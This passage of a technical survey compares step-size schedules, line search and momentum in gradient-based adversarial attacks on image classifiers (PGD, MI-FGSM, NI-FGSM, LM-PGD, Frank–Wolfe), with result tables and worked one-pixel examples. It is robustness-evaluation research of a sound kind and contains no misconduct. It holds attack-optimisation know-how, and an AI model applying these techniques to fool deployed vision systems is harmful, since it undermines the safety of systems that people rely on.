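Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, provide a fairly well-controlled test of such schedules. They ran the same attack, which switches between three surrogate losses, with different step rules on 15 defended CIFAR-10 models. Each run had 100 iterations, started at the clean image and used no momentum. Average robust accuracy was 55.76% with a fixed step of ε/4, 55.63% with tenfold drops in step size and 55.61% with cosine decay, which they restarted for each loss.

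Both schedules beat the fixed step on all 15 models, but they broke only about 13 to 15 more images out of 10,000. The largest difference on any model was 0.40 percentage points. The choice of loss mattered more. With the fixed step, switching losses lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points compared with the best single loss for each model.

Step-size schedules may matter more on models with unreliable gradients. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses tenfold drops in step size with Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by its recent gradients, and reports that the drops helped most on such models.

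The step size can also shrink separately for each pixel. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) also rewrites PGD as ordinary gradient ascent, with step size α/|gᵢ| for pixel i. This step size grows as the pixel's gradient gᵢ approaches zero, so Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, allow each pixel's step size only to decrease. They prove that their attack converges if the loss is concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere and has no separate local maxima. Deep networks don't generally meet this condition.

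Their experiments tested transfer attacks, which use one model's gradients to fool another. With a fixed-step sign attack, the success rate on the second model fell from 37.1% at iteration 2 to 15.5% at iteration 20. They attribute the fall to oscillation, but the attack may also have become too specialised to the first model. That specialisation would not be a problem in a white-box evaluation.

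### Random steps and steps from curvature

*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) uses random step sizes to break cycles. At each iteration, the attack draws a separate step size for every pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so that the average is a. In the two-pixel example with a = 0.04, once pixel 1 has reached its limit, each iteration has a 25% chance of moving pixel 2 into the range where the model fails. The chance of this happening at least once in ten iterations is 94%. Each iteration takes the same amount of computation as in PGD.

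They tested the attack on the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks from Mądry and colleagues:

| Network | Iterations | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, WITCHcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the advantage disappears with 100 iterations. PGD with 20 iterations and ten restarts also reaches 45.21%, with about twice the computation of 100 WITCHcraft iterations. On MNIST the advantage remains, and 100 steps of random size break more images than 500 steps of fixed size. Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning PGD's fixed step size on CIFAR-10 made it stronger, so part of the 20-iteration gap comes from a poor default. Because the random step sizes don't shrink over time, pixel values keep jumping around a maximum instead of settling.

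Two gradients are enough to estimate a good step directly. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, treat the loss along the step as a quadratic curve, whose slope changes at a constant rate. At the start, the slope in the direction s is ‖g‖₁. After a trial step of size α, it is ⟨s, g′⟩, where g′ is the new gradient. If the slope has fallen, extending the straight line between these two values shows where it reaches zero:

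α* = α / ( 1 − ⟨s, g′⟩/‖g‖₁ )

For pixel 2 in the two-pixel cycle, the slope is 2 before a step of 0.04 and −2 after it. The best step for that pixel is therefore α* = 0.04/2 = 0.02, which can be calculated from gradients PGD has already computed. Applied to both pixels, the formula gives 0.07 because it includes the large gradient of pixel 1, which is at its limit and can't move. An attack that uses this formula should leave out pixels that can't move.

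SORA uses the estimate for adversarial training with single-step attacks, which takes little compute but can leave a network suddenly losing nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, averages the slope ratio over past batches, caps the result at 2ε, and draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and that value. On PathMNIST, a dataset of medical tissue images, the trained network had an accuracy of 45.56% under ten-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 17.23% without the curvature-based step, but was still 45.35% when only the random draw was removed. On CIFAR-10, the rule chose the maximum step almost throughout training. These results show that the rule can produce more robust networks, but not how well it would work for evaluation. Since all images in a batch share one estimate, the rule can't correct a cycle on a particular image.

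### General constrained solvers

Optimisation software already combines line search with more careful choices of direction. PyGRANSO estimates curvature from past gradients, solves a small quadratic problem to choose a direction, and then runs an Armijo–Wolfe line search. The Wolfe condition on the slope rules out steps that are too short. PyGRANSO treats the perturbation budget as a constraint to satisfy along the way, rather than projecting, and stops when the constraint violation and its stationarity estimate are both small.

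Liang and colleagues call their adapted version PWCF. They combined the thousands of per-pixel limits into a few constraints, ran 40 iterations from each of ten random starting points, and continued from the most promising start for up to 400. They compared it with APGD on cross-entropy and on the margin loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. The figures are robust accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack:

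| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.03 | 90.81% | 69.44% | 67.71% | 88.71% | 68.20% | 67.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 94.61% | 81.81% | 81.06% | 81.99% | 81.02% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ 0.016 | 75.04% | 46.78% | 47.54% | 73.92% | 47.72% | 45.12% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 4.7 | 75.04% | 42.44% | 44.06% | 42.50% | 43.52% | 40.46% |

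With the margin loss, PWCF is about as strong as APGD under ℓ2 and slightly weaker under ℓ∞, but it takes about ten times as long. With cross-entropy under ℓ∞, it barely works. Liang and colleagues think this is because the gradient of cross-entropy grows as the loss rises, which upsets the balance between raising the loss and staying within the budget. When they used the solver to find the smallest adversarial perturbation for one CIFAR-10 image, the line search failed after about 25 iterations and left a poor solution, but multiplying the objective by a constant fixed this.

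PWCF found some adversarial examples that APGD missed. Under ℓ∞, adding its results to those of the two APGD runs lowered robust accuracy from 67.33% to 67.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.20% to 45.12% on ImageNet-100. Liang and colleagues did not include plain PGD in the comparison, and PWCF differs from APGD in its directions and how it handles the budget, as well as in its step sizes. The results therefore can't isolate the effect of line search, but they show that a rigorous line search isn't enough to make an attack stronger than APGD.

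## Adding momentum

A line search changes the size of each step but takes the direction from the current gradient alone. Momentum carries over part of the previous step, so earlier gradients also influence the direction. Adding momentum requires no extra passes through the network.

### Heavy-ball and Nesterov updates

Boris Polyak introduced heavy-ball momentum in 1964, and Yurii Nesterov published a variant in 1983. Let vₜ be the previous step and μ the fraction of it that carries over. For an attack that climbs the loss, the new step is

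heavy-ball: vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + α∇L(xₜ)

Nesterov: vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + α∇L(xₜ + μvₜ)

and both methods then set xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁. The only difference is where they take the gradient. Heavy-ball uses the current point, while Nesterov uses the point to which the carried-over step would lead.

Pixel 2 in the two-pixel example has a gradient of 2 − 100δ₂, so its best value is 0.02. Suppose δ₂ is 0.01, the previous step was 0.04, μ is 0.5 and α is 0.002. The carried-over step is then 0.02. Heavy-ball takes the gradient at 0.01, where it is +1, and moves to 0.032. Nesterov takes the gradient at 0.03, past the peak, where it is −1, and moves to 0.028. Both overshoot, but Nesterov overshoots less because its gradient term starts opposing the carried-over step one iteration earlier.

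Each method computes one gradient per iteration. But Nesterov runs the forward pass at the look-ahead point, so checking whether the model misclassifies xₜ itself takes an extra forward pass.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The classical results are about minimising a smooth convex function, which is equivalent to maximising a smooth concave one. On such problems, the distance from the best value shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t² with Nesterov's method, compared with 1/t for plain gradient steps. Heavy-ball does best on a quadratic when

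μ = ( (√M − √s) / (√M + √s) )²

where M is the largest curvature and s the smallest. If M is 100 times s, this gives μ = 0.67. In the long run, each heavy-ball iteration then multiplies the error by about 0.82, while the best fixed gradient step multiplies it by 0.98.

In *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, Long, Tao and colleagues explain why these results don't carry over to attacks. An attacker doesn't know M or s. Without a positive s, some proofs require μ to grow towards 1 and others require it to shrink towards 0, but attacks keep it constant. Attacks also use only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so the step doesn't shrink near a maximum. In addition, the loss of a deep network isn't concave.

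Projection can also make momentum slow to respond when a gradient changes sign. Without a perturbation budget, adding up past gradients is equivalent to adding a fraction of the last move, but projection onto a budget makes the two methods differ. For example, a pixel may have been at its upper limit for five iterations when its gradient turns negative. The sum of its past gradients is still positive, so an attack that follows the sum may hold the pixel at the limit for several more iterations. An attack that adds a fraction of the last move sends the pixel off the limit at once, because that move was zero.

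Long and colleagues designed an attack with a guarantee for convex problems by replacing the sign with adaptive step sizes and letting μ vary. Despite this guarantee, its white-box success rate was slightly lower than the standard momentum attack's on each of four undefended networks, for example 96.5% instead of 99.3% on a ResNet.

### Signs before or after accumulation

An attack can take the sign of each gradient and then add momentum, as APGD does, or accumulate the gradients and then take the sign of the total. The table shows how one pixel moves under each method with μ = 0.5, in multiples of α and ignoring the budget:

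| Gradient over four iterations | No momentum | Sign first | Sign last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −0.5, 0.75, −0.625 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 3, −1, 3, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −0.5, 0.75, −0.625 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Taking the sign first makes the length of the move approach α/(1 − μ) when the gradient keeps its sign and α/(1 + μ) when the sign alternates. It also discards the size of each gradient, so the second and third rows produce the same moves. Taking the sign last keeps the sizes, which reveals the upward trend in the third row, but every move has length α.

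In the two-pixel example with steps of 0.04, taking the sign last with μ = 0.5 gives exactly the same path as PGD, including the endless cycle between two points. Taking the sign first with the same μ reaches the best permitted point at the second step, but only because that value of μ happens to work. With μ = 0.07, pixel 2 keeps jumping between about 0.003 and 0.040, and the attack fails.

In *Adapting Step-size*, Tao and colleagues ran the sign-first and sign-last attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, attacking Inception-v3 and testing the resulting images on Inception-v4. The sign-first attack fooled Inception-v4 on 32.3% of images and the sign-last attack on 44.0%. But they set the momentum coefficient μ to 0.07 for the first and 1 for the second, so the gap could come from the amount of momentum rather than the order of operations.

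### Three effects claimed for momentum

The first claim is that momentum averages out oscillation. As the table shows, this works when the opposing gradients differ in size, because the larger ones set the direction of the average. In a symmetric cycle around a maximum, the gradients cancel and leave no consistent direction to follow. If the attack takes the sign after applying momentum, it will keep moving by α, and only a shorter step will let it settle.

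Momentum may also carry the attack past a shallow maximum. Suppose an attack with μ = 0.9 has climbed for a long time with gradients of equal size. If the gradient then reverses but keeps its size, the accumulated total stays positive for six more iterations, so the pixel's value keeps changing in the original direction. With μ = 0.5, the change reverses immediately. The same inertia can carry the attack past a high maximum or a narrow region of adversarial examples.

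The third claim is that momentum steadies the attack's direction. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) directly measures only this one of the three. Successive perturbations had a higher cosine similarity with momentum than without it. The paper argues that steadier directions help the attack escape poor local maxima, but it did not test whether the attack escaped any.

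They also mention a simpler explanation for their results, which is that steadier directions produce larger perturbations. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel that moves up eight times and down twice ends at 0.6ε, while one that moves up every time ends at ε. Both stay within the ℓ∞ budget, but only the second uses all of it.

### MI-FGSM

The attack that Dong and colleagues proposed is MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method. It accumulates gradients and takes the sign last:

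mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)

Dividing by ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁ gives every iteration's gradient an L1 norm of 1. Without this, steep early gradients could dominate the accumulated sum. The division also makes momentum less able to carry the attack past a shallow maximum, because the small gradients there count as much as the large ones on the way up.

They set ε to 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, with ten iterations, α = ε/10 and μ = 1. The attack starts at the clean image and needs no projection onto the ε-box, because ten steps of ε/10 cannot leave it. They compared it with I-FGSM, the same attack without momentum, and with the single-step FGSM. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images for attacks on Inception-v3:

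| Attack | Inception-v3 (attacked) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM (MI-FGSM) more than doubled the success rate on the two undefended networks whose gradients the attack had not used. It made no difference on the attacked network, because I-FGSM already fooled that network on every image. On three other networks attacked directly, I-FGSM succeeded 98.6% to 99.9% of the time, and MI-FGSM either matched it or was 0.1 percentage points lower.

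When Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2, success on other networks peaked near 1, where the attack adds up all the normalised gradients. They also found that MI-FGSM's success on other networks stayed high as iterations increased to ten, while I-FGSM's fell. Tao and colleagues later reported in *The Power of Decaying Steps* that MI-FGSM's success also falls in longer runs.

### NI-FGSM

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced heavy-ball momentum with Nesterov's. Their attack, NI-FGSM, differs from MI-FGSM only in taking the gradient at

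xₜ + αμmₜ

They kept ε = 16 and μ = 1. They list 16 iterations with a step of 1.6, although their rule α = ε/N would give a step of 1.0. On Inception-v3, the attack succeeded on 100.0% of images, compared with 99.5% for PGD. On Inception-v4, which it did not attack directly, it succeeded on 52.6%, compared with 17.3% for PGD.

These figures show the effect of momentum, but not of the look-ahead. Lin and colleagues tested the look-ahead by comparing NI-FGSM with MI-FGSM over 4 to 16 iterations, and NI-FGSM had higher success at the same number of iterations. Later results are mixed. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), attacks on a ResNet-34 fooled Inception-v3 on 38.1% of images with NI-FGSM and 36.8% with MI-FGSM. When the attacks targeted three networks at once, MI-FGSM fooled a fourth network more often than NI-FGSM did, on 32.2% of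 images compared with 29.5%.

The published formula may also make the look-ahead far too short. The actual step moves each pixel value by α, but the look-ahead moves it by αμ times the accumulated gradient, whose entries are tiny because the absolute values in each normalised gradient sum to 1. An input to Inception-v3 has 268,203 pixel values. After ten gradients with α = 1.6, the look-ahead moves each of them by less than 0.0001 brightness levels on average, so the gradient there is practically the same as at the current point. If an implementation divides by the mean absolute gradient instead of the sum, the look-ahead is 268,203 times longer. This choice doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the accumulated gradient.

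### Success on the attacked model and transfer

Most published gains from momentum are in how well attacks transfer to other models, which matters to an attacker who can't see the target model. Momentum helps a white-box robustness evaluation only if it finds adversarial examples on the attacked model that PGD misses.

An attack that raises the loss on one model may not transfer to others, because it can exploit peculiarities that they don't share. In *Adapting Step-size*, Tao and colleagues added adaptive step sizes to a momentum attack and found that it raised the loss faster than MI-FGSM, but its examples transferred less well to defended networks.

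Nor does better transfer have to come from momentum. The 2025 adaptive-matrix paper includes a comparison of several attacks on ResNet-34 with ε = 8/255. It also gives each attack's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals:

| Attack | Success on ResNet-34 | Transfer to Inception-v3 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 20.6% | 11.7 |
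| APGD | 99.6% | 20.8% | 10.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 36.8% | 30.3 |

APGD also uses momentum, but its adversarial examples transfer no better than those of I-FGSM. MI-FGSM changes the images much more, which is consistent with the explanation that it transfers better because it uses more of the perturbation budget. MI-FGSM fooled the attacked network on only 0.4% more of the images.

I-FGSM left more room for improvement when the same paper attacked the averaged logits of three undefended networks. It fooled them on 91.9%, 84.4% and 80.1% of images, while MI-FGSM fooled them on 97.5%, 95.7% and 93.1%, a white-box gain of 6 to 13 percentage points. However, both attacks took ten steps of ε/10, so any pixel that reversed once could not reach its limit. Longer steps with projection might have given I-FGSM much of the same gain without momentum.

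### Nesterov PGD with warm restarts

White-box tests on defended models are more relevant to robustness figures. Li (2021), in *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism*, attacked 13 defended CIFAR-10 models with ε = 8/255 on the first 1,000 test images. The attack, RWR-NM-PGD, combines PGD with Nesterov momentum and runs in cycles, each with cosine decay of the step size. Each new cycle starts from the last cycle's output rather than a new random point, so Li calls it a warm restart.

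The attack fooled the models on 46.3% of images on average, compared with 42.4% for PGD, and it did better on all 13. Almost half of the total gain came from two models:

| Model | PGD | RWR-NM-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scatter | 28.1% | 40.4% |
| MMC | 42.1% | 54.5% |
| Average of the other 11 | 43.7% | 46.1% |

Li changed the momentum, the step-size schedule and the restarts together without testing them separately, so we can't tell from these results how much momentum contributed. Li's version of Nesterov's update also multiplies the sign step by 1 + μ, which makes it up to twice as long for μ up to 1. Running the same cycles with μ = 0 and the same step lengths would isolate the effect of momentum.

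The published pseudocode is also unreliable. It subtracts the sign of the gradient, which would lower the loss instead of raising it. It also starts each new cycle from the previous cycle's output and projects around that output rather than the original input. As written, this would let the total perturbation exceed ε, although Li states that all perturbations stayed within the limit. Li also presents the rewritten update as saving a backward pass, but the standard form needs only one gradient per iteration too.

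### Scaling each step by past momentum

AdaMI, the attack that the adaptive-matrix paper proposes, keeps MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient m but replaces the sign with a division by its recent size. For each pixel i, it computes

uᵢ ← βuᵢ + (1 − β)mᵢ²

and moves the pixel by αₜmᵢ/√uᵢ before projecting. If β is 0, then √uᵢ equals |mᵢ| and the move is a sign step, as in MI-FGSM. With β close to 1, uᵢ changes slowly. If opposing gradients then shrink mᵢ to a tenth of its usual size, the pixel's step also shrinks to about a tenth. This could let a pixel settle near a maximum where MI-FGSM would keep jumping.

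*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* proves that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave. It justifies this assumption on the grounds that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the clean image and that the budget is small. But a function can rise between two points without being concave, and a small budget doesn't rule out several local maxima. The proof also applies to the average of the iterates, whereas the attack returns the last one.

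AdaMI and MI-FGSM both fooled ResNet-34 on every image tested. On the three-network ensemble, switching from MI-FGSM to AdaMI raised white-box success from 97.5% to 98.2%, from 95.7% to 96.6%, and from 93.1% to 96.2%. Both attacks use momentum, so the gain comes from scaling the steps.

### Frank–Wolfe with and without momentum

A comparison that changes only the momentum comes from Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-box Adversarial Attacks*. The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection. At each iteration, it finds the permitted perturbation w that the gradient predicts to be best, then moves part of the way towards it:

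δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)δₖ + γₖw, with γₖ = 2/(k + 2)

A weighted average of two permitted perturbations is always within the budget. The weight γₖ falls from 1 to 2/3, 1/2 and so on, so the steps tend to shrink. The momentum version chooses w from a running average of past gradients instead of the current one. Unlike MI-FGSM, it has a convergence guarantee for smooth non-convex losses, at the same rate as the plain method.

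Korotkova and Katrutsa tested both under an ℓ1 budget, where w spends the whole budget on the one pixel value with the largest gradient. The figures are accuracies under attack on 10,000 images, so lower means a stronger attack. The budget was 0.5 for logistic regression on MNIST and 64/255 for the two CIFAR-10 networks:

| Model | Iterations | Plain | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3 | 87.21% | 87.21% |
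| ResNet-56 | 5 | 92.25% | 92.23% |
| ResNet-56 | 10 | 92.08% | 92.13% |
| Vision transformer | 5 | 97.21% | 97.23% |
| Vision transformer | 10 | 92.08% | 97.22% |

Korotkova and Katrutsa conclude that the plain method is stronger, but the two versions differ by at most five images in every row except the last. The last row has the only large difference, and it probably contains a copying error, because the plain method's results on the transformer after ten iterations match those on ResNet-56, both in accuracy at all four budgets tested and in the average number of changed pixel values.

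They suggest that momentum makes the attack less effective by concentrating the change on fewer pixel values. After ten iterations on ResNet-56, the plain method had changed an average of 2.78 values per image, and the momentum version 2.01. A running average is slower to switch to a new pixel, which would explain this. But the budget was so small that even the stronger version lowered ResNet-56's accuracy only from 94.37% to 92.08%, so neither method had much room to outperform the other. Momentum could have quite a different effect under an ℓ∞ budget, where every pixel can change at once.

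## Line search and momentum combined in LM-PGD

Line-search & Momentum-PGD (LM-PGD) chooses each step size by line search and adds part of the previous step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, ran it on an image where PGD had stalled, and it found an adversarial example. They used this second attack to show that one way of weighting training images goes wrong when PGD gets stuck, and did not propose it as a tool for measuring robustness.

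### Least PGD steps

Standard adversarial training gives every image the same weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues for giving more weight to images near the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, because these are the easiest to attack. Since the distance to the boundary is hard to compute, the paper's method, GAIRAT, counts how many iterations PGD needs to produce a misclassified version of the image. Wang and colleagues call this count the least PGD steps.

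GAIRAT gets the count from the PGD run that adversarial training needs anyway. A counter starts at zero and rises by one at each iteration where the model still labels the current image correctly. With κ for the final count and K for the number of iterations, the image's weight is

w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

where λ sets how early the weights start to fall. With λ = 0 and ten iterations, a count of 3 gives a weight of 0.98, a count of 5 gives 0.5, a count of 7 gives 0.02 and a count of 10 gives 0.00005. If PGD gets stuck on an image, that image almost disappears from training, even if it has an adversarial example nearby.

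The highest count is also ambiguous. The counter checks the label before each step, so a ten-iteration run never checks the result of the last step. An image that the tenth step breaks therefore gets the same count as one that PGD cannot break at all. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that a small share of the images with a count of 10 were vulnerable.

The step count is also not a literal distance. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, while no pixel may move more than 8/255. In *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) found a low correlation between the number of steps and the length of the perturbation for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This held both for PGD and for DeepFool, an attack that looks for small perturbations. They explain that attacks follow curved paths, so two images equally far from the boundary can need very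 different numbers of steps. But they trust the step count as the measure of vulnerability and doubt the distance, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' view. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues' distances also come from attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary.

GAIRAT was also less robust than it appeared. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied one network's logits by ten during the attack, and its accuracy fell to 44%, from about 54% under ordinary PGD.

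### The update and its settings

With δ for the perturbation and v for the carried-over step, LM-PGD computes

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + αₜ · sign ∇L(x + δₜ, y)

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + vₜ₊₁ )

The step size αₜ is the value between a lower and an upper limit that gives the highest loss after the complete update:

αₜ = the α that maximises L( x + Π( δₜ + μvₜ + α · sign ∇L(x + δₜ, y) ), y )

The same α applies to every pixel, and every trial includes the momentum term μvₜ. Wang and colleagues set μ to 0.8 and the upper limit to 6/255. The lower limit is 4/255 for the first 15 iterations and 0 after that. Their experiments use a budget of 8/255, so the early steps are between half and three quarters of ε. (Their printed equations differentiate the loss with respect to the network's parameters. This must be a slip, because an attack has to differentiate with respect to the image.)

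LM-PGD takes the sign of the gradient before adding momentum, as APGD does. With μ = 0.8, the moves of a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign grow towards 5α. In the early phase, this limit is at least 20/255, which is more than the budget's full width of 16/255. If the sign alternates, the moves settle at about 0.56α, or between 2.2/255 and 3.3/255.

The equations also store v before projection, so pixels are slow to leave the edge of the budget, unlike in the APGD attack from Croce and Hein. With α = 4/255, a pixel whose gradient turns negative after five positive iterations does not leave its upper limit until the third iteration after the change.

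LM-PGD otherwise follows a similar plan to APGD, taking long steps first and short steps later. But it switches after a fixed 15 iterations, regardless of the loss, and does not return to the best point it has found.

### The evidence from one image

Wang and colleagues plot the loss of PGD and LM-PGD on a single image. PGD's loss stopped rising at about iteration 14, and the attack had not succeeded after 50 iterations, so the image's count was 50. LM-PGD's loss kept rising, and the attack succeeded at iteration 15 according to the text, or 14 according to the caption. GAIRAT would have treated this image as one of the safest in the training set.

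The paper uses one image to show that PGD can get stuck when an adversarial example exists, and one image is enough for that. But it doesn't show how often this happens or how often LM-PGD would help. It also doesn't show whether PGD was cycling, which a better step size would fix, or was stuck at a local maximum, which a better step size wouldn't fix.

The comparison also can't separate the effects of LM-PGD's changes, because Wang and colleagues didn't test momentum or line search alone. Nor do they give PGD's step size. If it was 2/255, as in their training, LM-PGD's steps were at least twice as long, and PGD with a fixed step of 4/255 might have succeeded too. The timing also suggests that line search contributed little. LM-PGD succeeded within its first 15 iterations, when the search could only choose between 4/255 and 6/255, and before the later phase in which it could have settled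 on a short step.

LM-PGD also needs more computation per iteration than PGD, though Wang and colleagues don't state how many step sizes they tried each time. If they tried five, 15 iterations of LM-PGD would take 90 forward and 15 backward passes, 105 in total, compared with 100 for 50 iterations of PGD. With the same number of passes, PGD could run for about 17 iterations from each of three random starting points, which may be a better use of them once the first run has stalled. A fair test would use many images, give each attack the same number of passes, and switch momentum and line search on and off separately.

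### Why LM-PGD does not repair the count

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why replacing PGD with LM-PGD is not an obvious way to improve GAIRAT's step counts. LM-PGD still follows gradients, so its step count still depends on the path it takes. Its steps also differ in length, so five steps on one image may cover a much greater distance than five steps on another.

Adding up the step lengths would fix the second problem but not the first, because a winding path would still be longer than a direct path to the same point. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the step count with a probabilistic margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. This margin varies continuously. However, the version they recommend measures it on the image that PGD produces, so a stuck run still makes a vulnerable image look safer than it is.

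### Heavy-ball momentum under Nesterov's name

Wang and colleagues describe the momentum in LM-PGD as Nesterov's, but their equations use heavy-ball momentum. The equations take the gradient at the current point, x + δₜ, rather than at the look-ahead point that Lin and colleagues use, and they also don't match Li's rearranged form of Nesterov's method.

Implementing LM-PGD from its description therefore produces a different attack from implementing its equations. The two attacks can give opposite results on the same input, as the one-pixel example below shows.

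### How momentum undermines the line search

LM-PGD loses line search's guarantee that a small enough α will raise the loss, because reducing α doesn't shrink the momentum term μvₜ. As α approaches zero, the trial point approaches δₜ + μvₜ rather than δₜ, and the loss may be lower there than at δₜ.

For example, suppose two pixels have gradients of 10 and 1, and momentum would move them by −3 and +3. Adding a sign step of α changes the loss, to first order, by

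10(α − 3) + 1(α + 3) = 11α − 27

Any α below about 2.5 should lower the loss, and shortening the step only lowers it further. A longer step may raise the loss, but curvature limits how far this prediction holds. Even when LM-PGD's lower limit on α falls to 0, the attack can't stay where it is, because the carried-over step still moves it. With α = 0, this step shrinks by only 20% per iteration, so it takes about ten iterations to fall to a tenth of its length.

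Optimisers for training networks have a similar problem. Lapucci and Pucci (2024), in *Effectively Leveraging Momentum Terms in Stochastic Line Search Frameworks for Fast Optimization*, study line searches that scale the gradient and momentum together. If the combined direction makes the objective worse, backtracking may keep shortening the step forever. Their method therefore checks the direction before searching, which LM-PGD does not do. If the check fails, the method can drop the momentum for that iteration, reduce it, reverse the direction, or use a small quadratic model to find a better mix of gradient and momentum.

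They also measured how often the last update pointed the wrong way. While training a network on MNIST with batches of 128 images, this happened 54,319 times when they compared the update with a completely new batch, but only 5 times with the same batch. An attack on one image is more like the second case, because its loss function stays the same. But those training runs used a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum, so they probably seldom overshot. In the two-point cycles that LM-PGD needs to escape, PGD's last step always points the wrong way, toward lower loss.

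Zhang, Shi and Gu (2026), in *Stochastic Heavy Ball with Polyak Step Size and Armijo Line Search*, combine momentum and line search with a convergence guarantee. They run the Armijo test on a trial step that follows the gradient alone, then take a much shorter gradient step and add the momentum. With momentum of 0.8, the shorter gradient step is only 0.56% of the trial step. For smooth problems without constraints, they prove that the gradient tends to zero if it is noise-free and the step size has a suitable upper limit. Their proof doesn't cover sign steps or projection onto a budget, and a zero gradient wouldn't rule out a higher maximum elsewhere.

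LM-PGD's lower limit on step size breaks the guarantee in a second way. In the first 15 iterations, the attack has to take a step of at least 4/255, even if every permitted step lowers the loss. This can be an advantage, because an attack that accepts only increases can't leave a local maximum by short steps. But while the limit applies, the search can't stop the attack from cycling.

### One pixel with two peaks

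A single pixel is enough to compare these attacks. Let d be the change to its brightness in units of 1/255, with a budget of −8 to 8, and let the loss be

- d, for d up to 3
- 6 − d, for d between 3 and 6
- 4(d − 6), for d above 6

The loss rises to a small peak of 3 at d = 3, falls to 0 at d = 6, and then climbs steeply to 8 at the edge of the budget. The model misclassifies the image when d is above 7. All attacks start at d = 0. The loss has no single slope at d = 3, so we assume the attacks use the slope of the falling side there, −1.

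| Attack | Value of d after each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step of 2 | 2, 4, 2, 4, … | cycles |
| Step of 2, halved until the loss rises | 2, 3, 3, … | stops at the small peak |
| Line search from 0 to 3 | 3, 3, … | stops at the small peak |
| Line search from 0 to 8 | 8 | succeeds |
| Heavy-ball, μ = 0.8, step of 2 | 2, 5.6, 6.48, 8 | succeeds |
| Nesterov, μ = 0.8, step of 2 | 2, 1.6, 3.28, 2.62, … | stays below 5 for 20 steps |
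| LM-PGD, search from 4 to 6 | 4, 3, −1.8, 0.36, 8 | succeeds |
| LM-PGD without momentum | 4, 0, 4, 0, … | cycles |
| LM-PGD with a lower limit of 0 | 3, 3, … | stops at the small peak |

Halving the step stops PGD from cycling, but the attack then goes to the nearest peak and still doesn't find the adversarial example. A line search up to 3 also fails because it doesn't reach past the dip, while one up to 8 succeeds because it compares both peaks. A single sign step of length ε also succeeds here, so even the older fast gradient sign method would break an image that PGD cannot.

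Heavy-ball momentum carries the pixel through the dip. After the second step, d is 5.6 and the gradient points back, but the carried-over step of 2.88 outweighs the new sign step of −2. The pixel therefore moves on to 6.48, where the loss is rising again. At d = 2, Nesterov's method computes the gradient at the look-ahead point, d = 3.6. The loss is falling there, so the pixel turns back. Using the look-ahead gradient makes the method settle faster on a problem with one peak, but here it keeps the attack near the wrong peak.

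Small changes can reverse these results. With μ = 0.5, heavy-ball momentum never takes the pixel past 5.4. After nine steps, Nesterov's lookahead point is at 5.97, just short of where the loss starts rising again. If the lookahead point had been 0.04 further along, the next step would have taken the pixel to 7.97 and the attack would have succeeded.

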